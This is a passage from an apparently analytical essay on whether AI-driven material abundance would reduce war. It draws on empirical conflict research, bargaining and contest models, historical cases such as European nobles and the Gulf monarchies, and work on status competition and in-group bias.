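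Ciccone (2025) has since supported the broader claim with a different method in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, which covers 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. World prices for crops such as coffee and cotton rise and fall mostly for reasons unrelated to politics in any one exporting country. He found that a rise of one standard deviation in these prices, which is fairly large by historical standards, made a civil war about 30% less likely to begin.

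An earlier study by Bazzi and Blattman found no such effect in the same data. The results differ because the studies used different methods to combine the prices of a country's exports into one index. Bazzi and Blattman updated the weight of each crop as exports changed. If farmers in a troubled region stop growing coffee, coffee then counts for less, so the start of a war can move the index even if no world price has changed. Ciccone kept the weights fixed so that only prices could move the index. His reasoning is sound, but a finding that depends on this choice deserves some caution.

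### Good jobs and rich prizes

When the price of a country's exports rises, its workers may earn more, which makes fighting less attractive. But its government also collects more revenue, which gives people more reason to seize power. Which effect is stronger should depend on how much labour the export needs. Growing coffee takes many workers, so a high price raises many people's wages, whereas an oilfield needs few workers, so most of the money goes to whoever controls it.

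Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, tested this by combining earlier research. They screened more than 3,300 records and found 46 studies that used changes in a commodity's world price as a natural experiment, comparing places that produced the commodity with places that did not. They could convert 88 estimates from 37 of these studies to a common scale. Each number below is the change in civil conflict, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in price.

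| Type of good | Estimates | Average in these studies | Average if effects vary by place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm goods | 45 | −0.021 | −0.009 (could be chance) |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Small-scale minerals | 16 | +0.004 | +0.004 (borderline) |
| Large-scale mining | 4 | about 0 (could be chance) | +0.003 (could be chance) |
| All types together | 88 | about 0 (could be chance) | +0.004 (could be chance) |

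Higher prices had no overall effect on conflict because the effects of different goods cancelled out. Higher farm prices were associated with less conflict, while higher prices for oil, and for gold and diamonds that people can mine by hand, were associated with more. Mining by hand employs many people, but armed groups can easily steal and carry gold and diamonds.

All the effects are small. The last column assumes that the true effect varies from place to place, so it is the better guide to places nobody has studied. In that column, the farm result could be due to chance. The oil result is the same in both columns. The countries studied were on average only 40% as wealthy as the world at large.

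Some studies of single commodities show the same mechanism. Crost and Felter found in 2019 that higher banana prices made conflict worse where large plantations grew the fruit, but not where smaller farms employed more people to grow the same crop. Andersen and colleagues found in 2022 that high oil prices increased civil conflict in countries with a lot of oil on land but reduced it in countries with offshore oil. Rebels can attack a pipeline much more easily than a platform at sea. The risk of conflict seems to depend on how many people share in the wealth and how easily someone else could take it.

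Laville and Mandon (2025), in *Internal conflicts and shocks*, cast doubt on part of this. They collected 2,464 estimates from 64 studies of how changes in local income affect local conflict. Studies that failed to find the expected effect were less likely to be published, which distorted the results. After correcting for this, they found that good times in farming still reduced the risk of conflict on average, but bad times in farming and booms in oil and mining had no average effect.

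Blair and colleagues had looked for the same bias and found no sign of it. The oil results don't quite contradict each other, because Laville and Mandon combined oil with minerals and looked only at local fighting, which might miss a struggle for the capital. But the evidence that oil money causes civil war now looks weaker than it did.

The opportunity-cost theory doesn't easily explain the difference between good and bad years. If people fought whenever farming paid too little, a bad harvest should raise the risk by about as much as a good one lowers it. Mandon suggests in the World Bank's *Do local economic conditions influence the risk of internal conflicts?* that grievances and the strength of the state also matter. A good harvest may give people a reason to stay at home, but after a bad one they may still have no cause to fight for or leader to follow.

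Wealth from superintelligent AI would be more like oil than coffee in that it would take few workers to produce. But researchers have mostly measured small changes in poor people's incomes, and material abundance would be a huge and lasting change. If citizens received their share whether or not they worked, the link between jobs and peace might no longer hold.

### Peace among rich states

Since 1945 the richest countries have hardly fought each other. Some scholars attribute this to wealth and trade, an idea called the capitalist peace. The British writer Norman Angell had already argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest no longer paid, because an invader who seized a modern economy would wreck the credit and trade that made it rich. Four years later Britain and Germany went to war, though they were among each other's best customers. Angell had said that war would be futile,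 not that it was impossible, and the result supported him on that point. But the war also showed that governments may fight even when they stand to lose money.

The political scientist Erik Gartzke revived the idea in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007). He gave three reasons why developed market economies would rarely fight each other:

- **Land matters less to them.** A modern economy depends on skills and finance, which an invader can't easily carry off.
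- **Their governments often want similar things,** so they have less to quarrel about.
- **Open capital markets make threats believable.** If a leader's threats scare investors away, going on with them costs money, which shows the other side that he is serious.

The third reason deals directly with information failures. Gartzke found that democracy no longer helped to explain peace once he took these economic factors into account. He also found that rich states have less reason to fight their neighbours over land but can afford to send forces far away, and some do. American and British strikes on Yemen fit this pattern.

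McDonald, in *The Invisible Hand of Peace*, also concludes that the capitalist peace has been stronger than the peace among democracies. He emphasises private property and free trade more than wealth. A government that must tax private owners needs their consent to go to war, whereas a government with its own income, such as from oilfields or state railways, can pay for a war without it. On this view, a rich country whose government owned the main source of wealth could be more dangerous than a poorer one where citizens owned it. Who owned superintelligent AI systems might then matter as much for peace as how much the systems produced.

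The main rival explanation is democracy. Established democracies have almost never gone to war with each other, perhaps because voters suffer from wars and can remove the leaders who start them. Allan Dafoe re-examined Gartzke's data in 2011 and found that democracy mattered again once he corrected how Gartzke had handled missing data and the time since each pair of countries had last fought.

Another explanation is that nuclear weapons make war so destructive that both sides would prefer a much wider range of settlements to fighting. This could explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a direct war, even though they distrusted each other and depended little on trade with each other. Nuclear weapons do not prevent all fighting, however. India and Pakistan both have them and fought in 2025.

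American power may also have helped, since the United States protected most of the rich democracies and discouraged them from arming against each other. UCDP's researchers wrote that the record number of conflicts supports those who think this era is ending. One of them, Therese Pettersson, told NPR that the data cannot show that particular American policies directly caused the rise, which began before the current administration.

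These explanations are very hard to separate because they apply to the same countries at the same time. Within about twenty years of 1945, Western Europe became rich, mostly democratic and closely tied by trade, and it came under American nuclear protection. France and Germany stopped fighting after three wars in seventy years, but every one of the explanations fits that change. A future of material abundance might keep the wealth but lose the democracy, trade ties and nuclear protection.

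### Has war declined?

If wealth prevents war, war should have declined as the world grew rich. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that most kinds of violence have declined, partly because of commerce and strong states. A review published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) points out that he describes a jagged and reversible decline in war, most of it after 1945, rather than the steady progress critics sometimes attribute to him.

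The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disputed the trend in *Only the Dead* (2019). Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes his finding that, apart from two jumps during the World Wars, the median rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. The world grew richer in both periods, so wealth cannot have been the main influence on this rate. Braumoeller gave more weight to international orders, such as the Concert of Europe after 1815 and the Western order after 1945. These orders reduced fighting among members, but he thought they also made conflict with outsiders more likely, according to a review in *Law & Liberty*.

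The deadliness of wars is harder to judge because a few huge wars account for most of the deaths. Clauset (2019) notes in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* that if Americans' heights varied as much as the sizes of wars, 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone who measured people in a random order would see long runs of tiny ones and might conclude that there were no giants left.

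Clauset, a computer scientist, applied this reasoning to the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Ten large wars, meaning those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began from 1914 to 1939, and only five began in the 64 years from 1940 to 2003. He simulated many histories in which the risk of war never changed, and about 62% of them contained a stretch of peace at least as long and as quiet as the one since 1940. Large wars would have to keep starting at the current low rate for about another century to be convincing evidence that the risk had fallen. If the risk has not changed, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is about 43% in any hundred years.

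War may still have declined, since a test that needs another century of data will miss many real improvements. Clauset says only that any change cannot have been dramatic. But average world income rose about tenfold over the period he studied. If each rise in income had made war much less likely, the effect would probably have been large enough to see.

Other researchers do see a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, looked at wars of all sizes instead of only the largest, and found that 1950 was the most likely point at which wars between states became less deadly. In a study by Spagat and van Weezel, one of several compared in the *Hemoclysm Working Paper*, a drop after 1950 appears only when the researchers divide deaths by world population. Clauset objects to this because a growing population in Canada would not make a war in Yemen any larger.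 Dividing by population is the right way to measure an individual's risk, but total deaths are a better guide to how states behave. Even if 1950 was a turning point, it came just after the first Soviet nuclear test and the founding of NATO, so the date does not favour wealth over the other explanations.

Wars between states are rarer than civil wars but much larger on average. Figures in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) imply that wars between states made up about a sixth of all wars since 1946 but caused nearly half of the battle deaths. Clauset and colleagues also found that civil wars tend to calm down once they become very large, while wars between states carry a lasting risk of further escalation. Wealth seems to protect against civil wars better than against wars between states. If it ended civil wars but left rivalry between states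 in place, the world would have far fewer wars but could still have a catastrophic one.

### Nobles with full tables

We can learn little from national averages about people who already had plenty. European nobles are a better test, since they seldom went hungry and left good records. The economic historian Neil Cummins studied more than 115,000 nobles who lived between 800 and 1800, using genealogies collected by the Mormon Church. By his estimate, roughly three in ten noblemen died in battle before about 1550, so wealth did not keep medieval noblemen out of war. After that, the share fell to fewer than one in twenty.

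Comfort is an unlikely reason for the fall, because nobles did not suddenly become comfortable around 1550. Changes in warfare and government fit the timing better. Infantry with pikes and guns could beat armoured horsemen, and cannon could break open a castle. Kings hired professional soldiers, who did not need to be noble, and suppressed the private armies that lords had used to fight each other. The historian Lawrence Stone found that about three quarters of English peers in the 1540s had fought in a war, compared with about a quarter by 1576. Lords increasingly took their grievances to the royal court or to a judge.

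The sociologist Norbert Elias argued that life at court also changed the nobles' manners and feelings. A man who depended on the king's favour had to control his temper and compete through dress, marriage and conversation. But around 1600, French gentlemen still killed each other in so many duels that contemporaries put the dead in the thousands. Duels are not war, but they show that these men still fought over honour despite their wealth.

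Wars continued after nobles stopped dying in them. The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 killed millions, mostly commoners who died of hunger and disease. Nobles still commanded many of the armies. Cummins's figures therefore measure how much danger elites faced, not how often they chose war.

Noble wealth also differed from material abundance. It was mostly land, which one family could gain only if another lost it, and a younger son might inherit none. Many nobles held their estates in return for military service, a duty modern heirs don't have, and their whole class justified its privileges by fighting. Still, nobles fought for centuries even though they had enough to eat, and an outside power strong enough to enforce its verdicts could reduce the fighting.

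### Comfortable citizens, rival rulers

The oil-rich monarchies of the Persian Gulf are the closest modern case. Citizens of Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) pay no income tax on their wages and receive free health care and schooling, and many have secure government jobs. Foreign workers, who make up nearly nine tenths of the population in Qatar and the UAE, do most of the hard labour. Much as in some visions of life with AI, the citizens live on wealth they did little to produce.

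The Gulf states have mostly been peaceful at home. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Qatar and the UAE saw almost no protest. Saudi Arabia, which is less rich per person, promised its people about $130 billion in new spending on housing, jobs and pay. Bahrain had less oil money than its neighbours and a Shia majority that resented its Sunni rulers. It had a serious uprising, which the government put down with the help of Saudi troops and Emirati police. Money and policing both seem to have helped keep the peace, but we can't tell from these cases how much each contributed.

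Abundance did much less to settle disputes between the rulers. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar, and the Saudis closed its only land border. They objected to Qatar's support for Islamist movements and its relations with Iran, and demanded that it shut down the television network Al Jazeera. Shortage had little to do with the dispute. Qatar was rich enough to fly in thousands of dairy cows when the closure cut off its milk. The dispute ended in January 2021 without a war, although Kuwait's ruler hinted in 2017 that mediation had prevented military action. Wealth was not the only thing that kept Qatar safe, since it hosted a large American air base and Turkey sent troops to support it.

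Saudi Arabia and the UAE did go to war in Yemen, one of the poorest Arab countries. They intervened in 2015 against the Houthis, whom they saw as allies of Iran. The United Nations Development Programme estimated that the war had caused 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, mostly from causes such as hunger and disease. Saudi Arabia and the UAE later backed rival Yemeni factions. In December 2025 Saudi aircraft bombed the port of Mukalla to destroy what Saudi Arabia said was a shipment of Emirati weapons for southern separatists. The UAE denied the charge and withdrew its remaining troops.

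A few oil monarchies can't represent all rich societies, because their citizens had little say over war and their rulers knew that the oil would one day run out or lose its value. A democracy with secure abundance might behave differently. But the war in Yemen shows that a government can hire foreigners to fight when its own people are too comfortable to want to. The Saudi-led coalition paid thousands of Sudanese to do much of the ground fighting. Some came from Darfur, where a single payment could be worth more than a family would otherwise earn in years.

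## What would abundance do to the incentive to fight?

Medieval nobles and Gulf rulers had plenty, but nobody has yet lived in a world where everyone did. We can use the bargaining model to reason about such a world, and it suggests that the incentive to fight depends less on how much wealth there is than on how strongly people still want more.

### A bigger prize

In the earlier example, A and B are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of the good they dispute, so each insists on at least 40% of it. If the good were a thousand times larger and both sides had linear preferences, meaning that they gain as much from each further unit as from the first, the bargaining range would still run from 40% to 60%. War would give each side an even chance of the 80% that survives, which is worth 40% of the good on average. Fighting is worth p(1 − d)V to A, where V is the size of the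 good, and a peaceful share s is worth sV, so V cancels when the two are compared. For the same reason, a larger prize neither eases nor worsens the information failures and commitment problems described earlier.

This neutrality depends on the damage growing in proportion to the prize. In Fearon's $100 example, war costs each side a fixed $20. If the prize rose to $100,000 and the cost stayed at $20, the range of splits that both sides prefer to war would shrink to between 49.98% and 50.02%, and even a tiny disagreement about who would win could eliminate it. Abundance could raise or lower the damage. A rich economy may be easy to wreck, but machines that reduce the cost of building can also reduce the cost of repairs.

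Economists have found a similar neutrality in civil wars. People in a poor country give up little by joining a rebellion, but they also have little to win. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009), in *Economic Shocks and Civil War*, conclude that low opportunity cost therefore cannot explain why poor countries have more civil wars, though it can explain why civil wars follow sudden losses of income. Blattman and Miguel explain in their review that a temporary slump makes fighting more attractive now without changing the long-run value of victory.

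An example in the spirit of that model, but not taken from it, shows the difference. Suppose each side will earn 20 this year, and all later years together are worth 100 to each. A surprise attack by either side would cost both of them this year's income but give the attacker a 55% chance of taking both sides' later income. Peace is worth 120 to each side and attacking is worth 110 (55% of 200), so neither attacks. Multiplying all the incomes by a thousand would not change that choice. But if a bad harvest cuts each side's income this year to 5, peace is worth only 105, while attacking is still worth 110. No payment from one side to the other can then prevent an attack, because each needs at least 110 to keep the peace and they have only 210 between them.

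By the same arithmetic, expecting a boom from superintelligence can increase the incentive to attack, as a slump does, because this year's income is small compared with the future. If each side still earns 20 this year but expects later years to be worth 1,000, peace is worth 1,020 and a surprise attack is worth 1,100. Blattman and Miguel write that Chassang and Padró i Miquel's framework predicts the opposite, that expected growth reduces the risk of war today. In this example, that is true only if war would damage the growth itself. An attack would be worth less than peace if it destroyed more than about 7% of the future value.

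Fear can start a war even when a group is prospering. *Mutual fear and civil war* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) describes groups that compare the income they would lose by mobilising with the danger that someone will attack them first. If neither side can see how the other's economy is doing, a prosperous group may strike because it suspects that its neighbour is desperate. Abundance would remove this fear only if each group could see that the others were also well off.

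### When people have enough

Few people have linear preferences about food or houses. A person with satiable preferences gains little from more resources past some point. Economists use a number called utility to describe how much a person values an outcome. A simple utility formula for satiable preferences is u(w) = w/(w + 1), where w is the person's resources. Utility is 0 with no resources, 0.5 with 1 unit and 0.9 with 9 units, and it gets closer to 1 as resources grow but never reaches it.

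Suppose two such sides dispute a prize of 2 units, with even odds and a fifth of the prize lost in war. The winner would get 1.6 units, which has a utility of about 0.62. The loser would get nothing, so war has an expected utility of about 0.31 for each side. A guaranteed 0.44 units has the same utility, so each side would accept any share of the prize above about 22% rather than fight.

With a prize of 2,000 units, the winner would get 1,600, which has a utility of 0.999, so war is worth almost exactly 0.5. A single guaranteed unit is worth as much. Each side therefore accepts any guaranteed share above about 0.05%, because winning 1,600 units is hardly better than having 20, while losing everything is a disaster.

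The next table gives the range of shares for A that both sides prefer to fighting.

| Preferences | Prize of 2 | Prize of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both linear | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% |
| A linear, B satiable | 40% to 78% | 40% to 99.95% |
| Both satiable | 22% to 78% | 0.05% to 99.95% |

The range stays narrow only when both sides are linear. If only A is linear, peace is easy to reach but may be very unequal. A still insists on 40%, while B would rather give up nearly everything than fight. So people who want only a comfortable life could lose most of the world's wealth to someone who always wants more.

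A wide bargaining range also lets two sides reach a deal when both overestimate their chances of winning. Two linear sides cannot agree if each puts its own chance above 62.5%. For two satiable sides, that threshold rises to about 81% when they dispute 2 units and to 99.96% when they dispute 2,000.

Abundance makes power shifts easier to manage, but they remain dangerous. In the earlier example, B was about to become the weaker side and needed a steady 56% of the good to refrain from attacking. If both sides are satiable and the good is worth 2,000 units a year, B needs only about 0.12%. Nothing forces A to keep giving B that share once A is stronger, but A would gain only about 2 units out of 2,000 by cutting B's share to the least B would then accept. If B expects A to make this cut anyway, B still prefers to attack now.

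Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, make the same point more generally. War is a gamble, and anyone who dislikes risk prefers a certain share to a gamble with the same average return. They expect leaders to share most people's dislike of large risks. To their knowledge, no one has worked out how this dislike affects bargaining when the sides are uncertain about many things at once, as they are in real wars.

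The dramatic result depends on people reaching a point where they have enough. If utility instead grows with the square root of wealth, a person gains less from each further unit but always wants more. With the same odds and damage, each side insists on 20% whether the prize is 2 units or 2 billion. The range of splits both sides would accept is wider than for linear preferences, but it doesn't widen as the prize grows.

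Satiation also restrains a side only if it might lose. A satiable side with a 99% chance of winning the 2,000 units would insist on nearly 5% of them, but one certain to win would insist on 80%, as a linear side would. A superintelligent adviser that helped one side win without risk would remove most of the protection that abundance gives the other side.

Finally, the example assumes that the loser ends up with nothing. Suppose instead that each side has 1,000 units that it would keep even if it lost the war, and they dispute 2 more. The range returns to roughly 40% to 60%, because a person's utility is almost linear over such a small change. But the 2 units are worth so little to either side that any serious cost from outside the dispute, most obviously death, would outweigh them.

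### The price of a life

So far, the model has counted only the part of the prize that war destroys. Suppose each side also loses c in lives and suffering, measured in the same units as the prize, and values the prize linearly. A will then accept any share of at least p(1 − d) − c/V, and B will let A have up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d) + c/V. The gap between these limits is d + 2c/V.

With a prize of 100 and the usual odds and damage, an added loss of 10 for each side widens the range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting from 40–60% to 30–70%. If the prize then grows to 100,000 while the loss stays at 10, the range shrinks almost back to 40–60%. So if people put a fixed value on lives, those lives would count for less relative to the prize as it grew.

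People seem to value their lives more as they get richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, say that rising incomes make societies spend a larger share of their wealth on reducing the chance of death. They think this would make a society enriched by AI more cautious, as long as it got rich before AI posed catastrophic risks.

Satiable preferences explain why the effect could be strong. Suppose someone with wealth w has utility w/(w + 1) while alive and zero when dead. With 1 unit of wealth, they would give up about 2% of it to avoid a 1% risk of death. With 1,000 units, they would give up about 91%, because having 90 units is nearly as good as having 1,000 and both are far better than being dead. If the prize in the earlier example grew tenfold, to 1,000, while the value placed on the lives lost grew twentyfold, to 200, the range would widen to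 between 20% and 80%.

This protection assumes that whoever chooses war also bears the loss of life. A ruler who hires poor foreigners to fight, as the Gulf coalition did in Yemen, largely avoids that loss, and one with an army of machines might avoid it altogether. If war killed nobody, c would be zero and the range would shrink back to d. If the machines fought each other far from anything valuable, d might fall as well. With d at 2%, linear sides would agree only on a split between 49% and 51%. But machines can also bomb cities, so using them would eliminate deaths only if both sides left civilians alone.

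### Fighting instead of working

The bargaining model takes each side's strength as given. Economists also use contest models, in which each side decides how much effort to put into winning. In the simplest version, two equal sides compete for a prize worth V, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Each unit of effort costs w, which we can think of as the wage a fighter could have earned by working.

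When both sides put in effort G, one more unit raises a side's chance of winning the prize V by about 1/(4G), which is worth V/(4G). Each side adds effort until this gain equals the wage w, so G = V/(4w). With a prize of 400 and a wage of 10, each side hires 10 fighters. An eleventh would raise a side's average winnings by about 9.5, which is less than the wage.

If the prize and the wage both double, each side still hires 10. But if the prize doubles to 800 while the wage halves to 5, each hires 40. A society can therefore become more violent as it grows richer, if its people's work loses value.

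In every case, each side spends a quarter of the prize, so the contest uses up half of it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also study a version in which the sides fight over what they produce. In its simplest form, equally productive sides each put half their resources into arms and half into production, however productive they are. Better technology increases the prize, but also the production a side gives up by arming.

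If one side is four times as productive as the other, the less productive side buys twice as many arms and wins two times out of three. It fights harder because it has less to gain from working. People whose skills AI had made worthless could be in this position, though only if they could still fight effectively.

A peace settlement does not necessarily reduce arms spending. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if two sides expect to divide the goods according to each side's chance of winning a war, they arm just as heavily as if they expected to fight. Both are still better off than in a war because nothing is destroyed. Abundance could therefore lead to a heavily armed peace, unless the sides found a way to share that depended less on military strength.

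Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2008), in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, extend this reasoning to a whole economy with two industries, one relying mainly on labour and the other on capital, such as machines. Their model fits the earlier contrast between coffee and oil, and also predicts that growth in the capital-intensive industry pushes wages down. In one of their numerical examples, a 5% improvement in that industry raises total output, but larger improvements reduce it because so many workers leave their jobs to loot.

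The commodity-price studies give this theory only modest support. If it is right, wealth from AI could have the same effect as wealth from oil. Captured AI might still be harder to use than a captured oilfield, because its owners could lock or destroy it and it might depend on chips and electricity the attacker did not control. But a modern economy is hard to loot partly because skilled people can leave or refuse to work, and AI with those skills could not always do the same.

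Shared ownership could reduce fighting in two ways. First, it could give people more to lose by taking up arms. If each fighter in the last example would forfeit a yearly dividend of 15, the cost per fighter would rise from 5 to 20, and each side would again hire 10 fighters instead of 40. Second, it could put wealth where a rebel cannot seize it. If three quarters of the prize of 800 belonged securely to individual citizens, only 200 would remain to fight over, and each side would also hire only 10 fighters. Share certificates alone would not make that wealth secure, because whoever captured the data centres could stop paying dividends.

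In these models, an unconditional income, such as a basic income from AI, would have no such effect, because people would still receive it if they became looters. Dal Bó and Dal Bó find that a wage subsidy funded by a tax on capital does reduce conflict, and in some of their examples a subsidy of 10% ends it. The result for unconditional income depends on linear preferences, meaning that people value each extra dollar as much as the last. If people instead valued extra money little once they had enough, those with a secure income would have little to gain from looting and could lose their lives, so an unconditional payment could still keep them from fighting.

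The results for wages also require fighting to use more labour relative to capital than the rest of the economy does. If machines did the fighting, people's wages would no longer deter it. In the simple contest, w would be the cost of running a machine, which abundance might make very low. Each side would still spend a quarter of the prize, but that money would buy far more force.

Contest models are poorly suited to predicting whether war will happen at all. Blattman and Miguel point out that the typical contest model treats arming and fighting as the same thing, so it always predicts some conflict, whereas most real disputes stay peaceful. It also treats each side as a single actor, although individual rebels may prefer to stay at home and let others take the risk. The fourfold rise in effort is therefore a warning that AI wealth might push people toward conflict, not a forecast of how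 many would fight.

### What the very rich would want next

Whether people can be satisfied may depend on how rich they are. Someone can have enough food and still want something else without limit. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) argues that people who became millions of times richer would spend most of their wealth on whichever want faded most slowly as it was met. That could be helping others, but it could also be a longer life, an ideology, galaxies to collect or a larger monument than a rival's.

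A small change to the formula for satiable preferences shows what this would do to the bargaining range. Suppose that a person's utility is w/(w + 1) plus w/1,000. The second term is a linear want that a poor person would barely notice. With the usual odds and damage, two such people would each insist on 22% of a prize of 2 units but only about 0.7% of a prize of 200. At 2,000 units the linear want begins to matter, and each insists on about 15%. At 2 million units each insists on almost 40%, about the same as people with purely linear preferences. Peace is easiest when people are rich enough to be comfortable but not so rich that only the linear want still matters.

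The essay offers some evidence that great wealth does not make people focus mainly on others. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. These figures don't show that billionaires would fight for more, since some may already have everything they want to buy.

Forethought also points out that timing could matter. If groups agreed now on how to divide future wealth, many people might be content with a guarantee of the goods that satisfy them quickly. Once they had those goods, they would bargain over their linear wants, which are much harder to satisfy. But an agreement made before abundance would have to survive large power shifts.

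*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the same two authors, is more hopeful about the period before abundance arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research so much that a century of technological progress could take less than a decade. If leaders understood how much there was to gain, they might care more about getting through this period safely than about winning a slightly larger share. The paper argues that for the United States and China, which might otherwise sabotage each other, a smaller share of an enormous total could be worth more than what either could expect from winning the competition.

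Suppose cooperation would produce a total of 1,000 and guarantee the weaker country 30%, while a struggle would leave only 100 for the winner. With even odds of winning, the weaker country would get 50 on average by fighting, far less than the 300 it would get by cooperating. Even two countries that valued each additional unit as much as the last would accept any split that gave each at least 5%. But these results depend on the struggle destroying 90% of the total. If the winner could still get the whole 1,000, fighting would be worth 500 on average to the weaker country, and 30% would no longer satisfy it.

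The argument therefore applies best to rivals who believe a struggle would ruin the boom, for instance by causing a disaster with unsafe AI. It is weaker for a country that expects to seize the lead quickly and keep the gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn that a small early lead could grow into lasting dominance, and that the wealth could end up in a few hands. For the argument to hold, leaders would also have to foresee the abundance while they were still poor enough to be tempted to fight.

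## What would people still have to fight over?

Some things stay scarce in even the richest society because one person or group can have them only if others do not. Cheap machines could give everyone a good house, but they could not give everyone the best house, the presidency or sole possession of Jerusalem. People usually argue or go to court over such things, so a claim that they would fight over them needs evidence that people also organise to kill for them.

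### Rank

*The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of the economist Hirsch's 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, describes positional goods, which people value for having more of them than others do. Economic growth cannot satisfy everyone's wish for social distinction or a leading position, because one person can rise in rank only if someone else falls. Hirsch expected families to spend a growing share of their income on these goods as they became richer.

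Abundance need not make people compete more for rank, according to *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway. When everyone gets richer, outdoing the neighbours also costs more, and the added expense may discourage people more than their greater wealth encourages them. Competition could therefore either increase or decrease.

Families can compete for rank by buying bigger cars, but states can also use their armies, and the best evidence that competition for rank leads to violence concerns states. Lebow's count, in which standing was the most common motive for war, relied on judgments about what past rulers had wanted. In *Fighting for Status* (2017), the political scientist Jonathan Renshon instead estimated each state's standing from its place in a network of states, and looked for states with less standing than their power would suggest. According to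 *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of the book, these states started more wars and lesser military disputes. Starting and winning disputes also tended to raise a state's standing, which may be why states fight for rank.

Minor powers do this too, because governments mostly compare themselves with their peers. One of Renshon's cases is Egypt, which sent tens of thousands of soldiers into Yemen's civil war in the 1960s while competing with Saudi Arabia to lead the Arab world.

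Renshon's measure counts a state as dissatisfied if it is powerful but gets little recognition, which makes it hard to separate the effects of dissatisfaction from those of power. One of the reviewers, Robert Trager, asks whether some of the findings about whom such states attack simply reflect their power. The same doubt applies to the main result, since powerful states are more able to fight wars. The political scientist Seulah Choi instead measured whether a state was losing its place in diplomatic networks. She found in nearly 200 years of data that such states were more likely to start disputes, but these include threats and shows of force, and most never become wars.

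Individual cases are no easier to interpret. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned that if Russia abandoned Serbia it would have to take "second place among the Powers". Renshon thinks this mostly reflected a concern for status. Jack Levy, who introduced the reviews, thinks Russian leaders feared for their influence in the Balkans and the balance of power. He also points out that Germany gave up its costly naval race with Britain in 1911–12, when it could not mount a serious challenge at sea. Even if Germany had built its fleet for status, it was not willing to fight for status at that point.

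People can also seek status in different pursuits. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that fewer people would feel like failures if a society did not agree on which achievements mattered most. A chess champion loses no status when a neighbour wins a prize for roses. States can also seek status in different ways, as Norway has done through humanitarian work. MacDonald and Parent suggest in *The Status of Status in World Politics* that researchers may have overlooked ways in which status helps states avoid conflict. Abundance would give people more time for pursuits like chess and gardening, but these would not satisfy someone who wants to rule or to make others afraid.

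### Fighting out of boredom

Some people might fight because peace bored them. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama predicted this in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992). He argued that people want recognition as well as comfort, and that some want to be recognised as superior. If earlier generations had already won every just cause, these people would "struggle for the sake of struggle" and turn against peace and prosperity. He pointed to the well-off students who rebelled in Paris in 1968 and the crowds that welcomed war in 1914.

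Neither example is strong. The Paris students built barricades but did not start an armed rebellion. Historians have found that the cheering crowds of 1914 were largely urban and middle class, and that many people, especially in the countryside, were anxious or resigned. The crowds also did not make the decision to go to war.

The evidence that comfortable people will fight is better than the evidence that boredom makes them fight. In 2003 the economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková compared 129 dead fighters from the Lebanese group Hezbollah with the country's population. About 28% of the fighters had been poor, against 33% of the population, and the fighters were also better educated. But they had an obvious cause to fight for, since Israel was occupying part of southern Lebanon.

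The American philosopher William James had already proposed a remedy in *The Moral Equivalent of War* (1910). He was a pacifist, but he thought other pacifists underrated the courage and self-sacrifice that people admire in war. He wanted to conscript young men into an army against nature and send them to work in coal mines, on road gangs and on fishing fleets in December.

Abundance would spoil this plan, because machines would do the mining and the conscripts would know that nobody needed their work. Fukuyama hoped that business, politics and dangerous sports such as mountaineering would absorb ambitious people. Mountaineering, at least, doesn't have to be useful to satisfy climbers. Combative sports are a more doubtful substitute for war. In 1973 the anthropologist Richard Sipes compared ten warlike societies with ten peaceful ones and found combative sports in nine of the warlike societies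 but only two of the peaceful ones. The sample is too small to show that sport encourages war, but the result counts against the idea that sport reduces the urge to fight.

### Us and them

People may also divide into hostile groups when they have nothing to gain. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), Tajfel, Billig and colleagues tested how little it takes to make people favour their own group. In the first experiment, 64 Bristol schoolboys aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots they had seen on a screen. The researchers told each boy privately that he was in a group of high guessers or low guessers, but they had assigned him at random. In the second experiment, they told 48 boys that their groups were based on whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky.

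Each boy then divided small sums of money between pairs of other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could not give any to himself. In one set of choices, he could give 19 points to a member of his own group and 25 to a member of the other, or 13 to each, or 7 to his own and 1 to the other. The first option gives his own group the most money, and the last puts it furthest ahead of the other group.

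The boys favoured their own group. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) reports that people in such experiments cared more about their group's lead over the other group than about how much their own received, though many also tried to be fair. For people who think this way, money itself is a positional good, so making everyone richer would not satisfy them.

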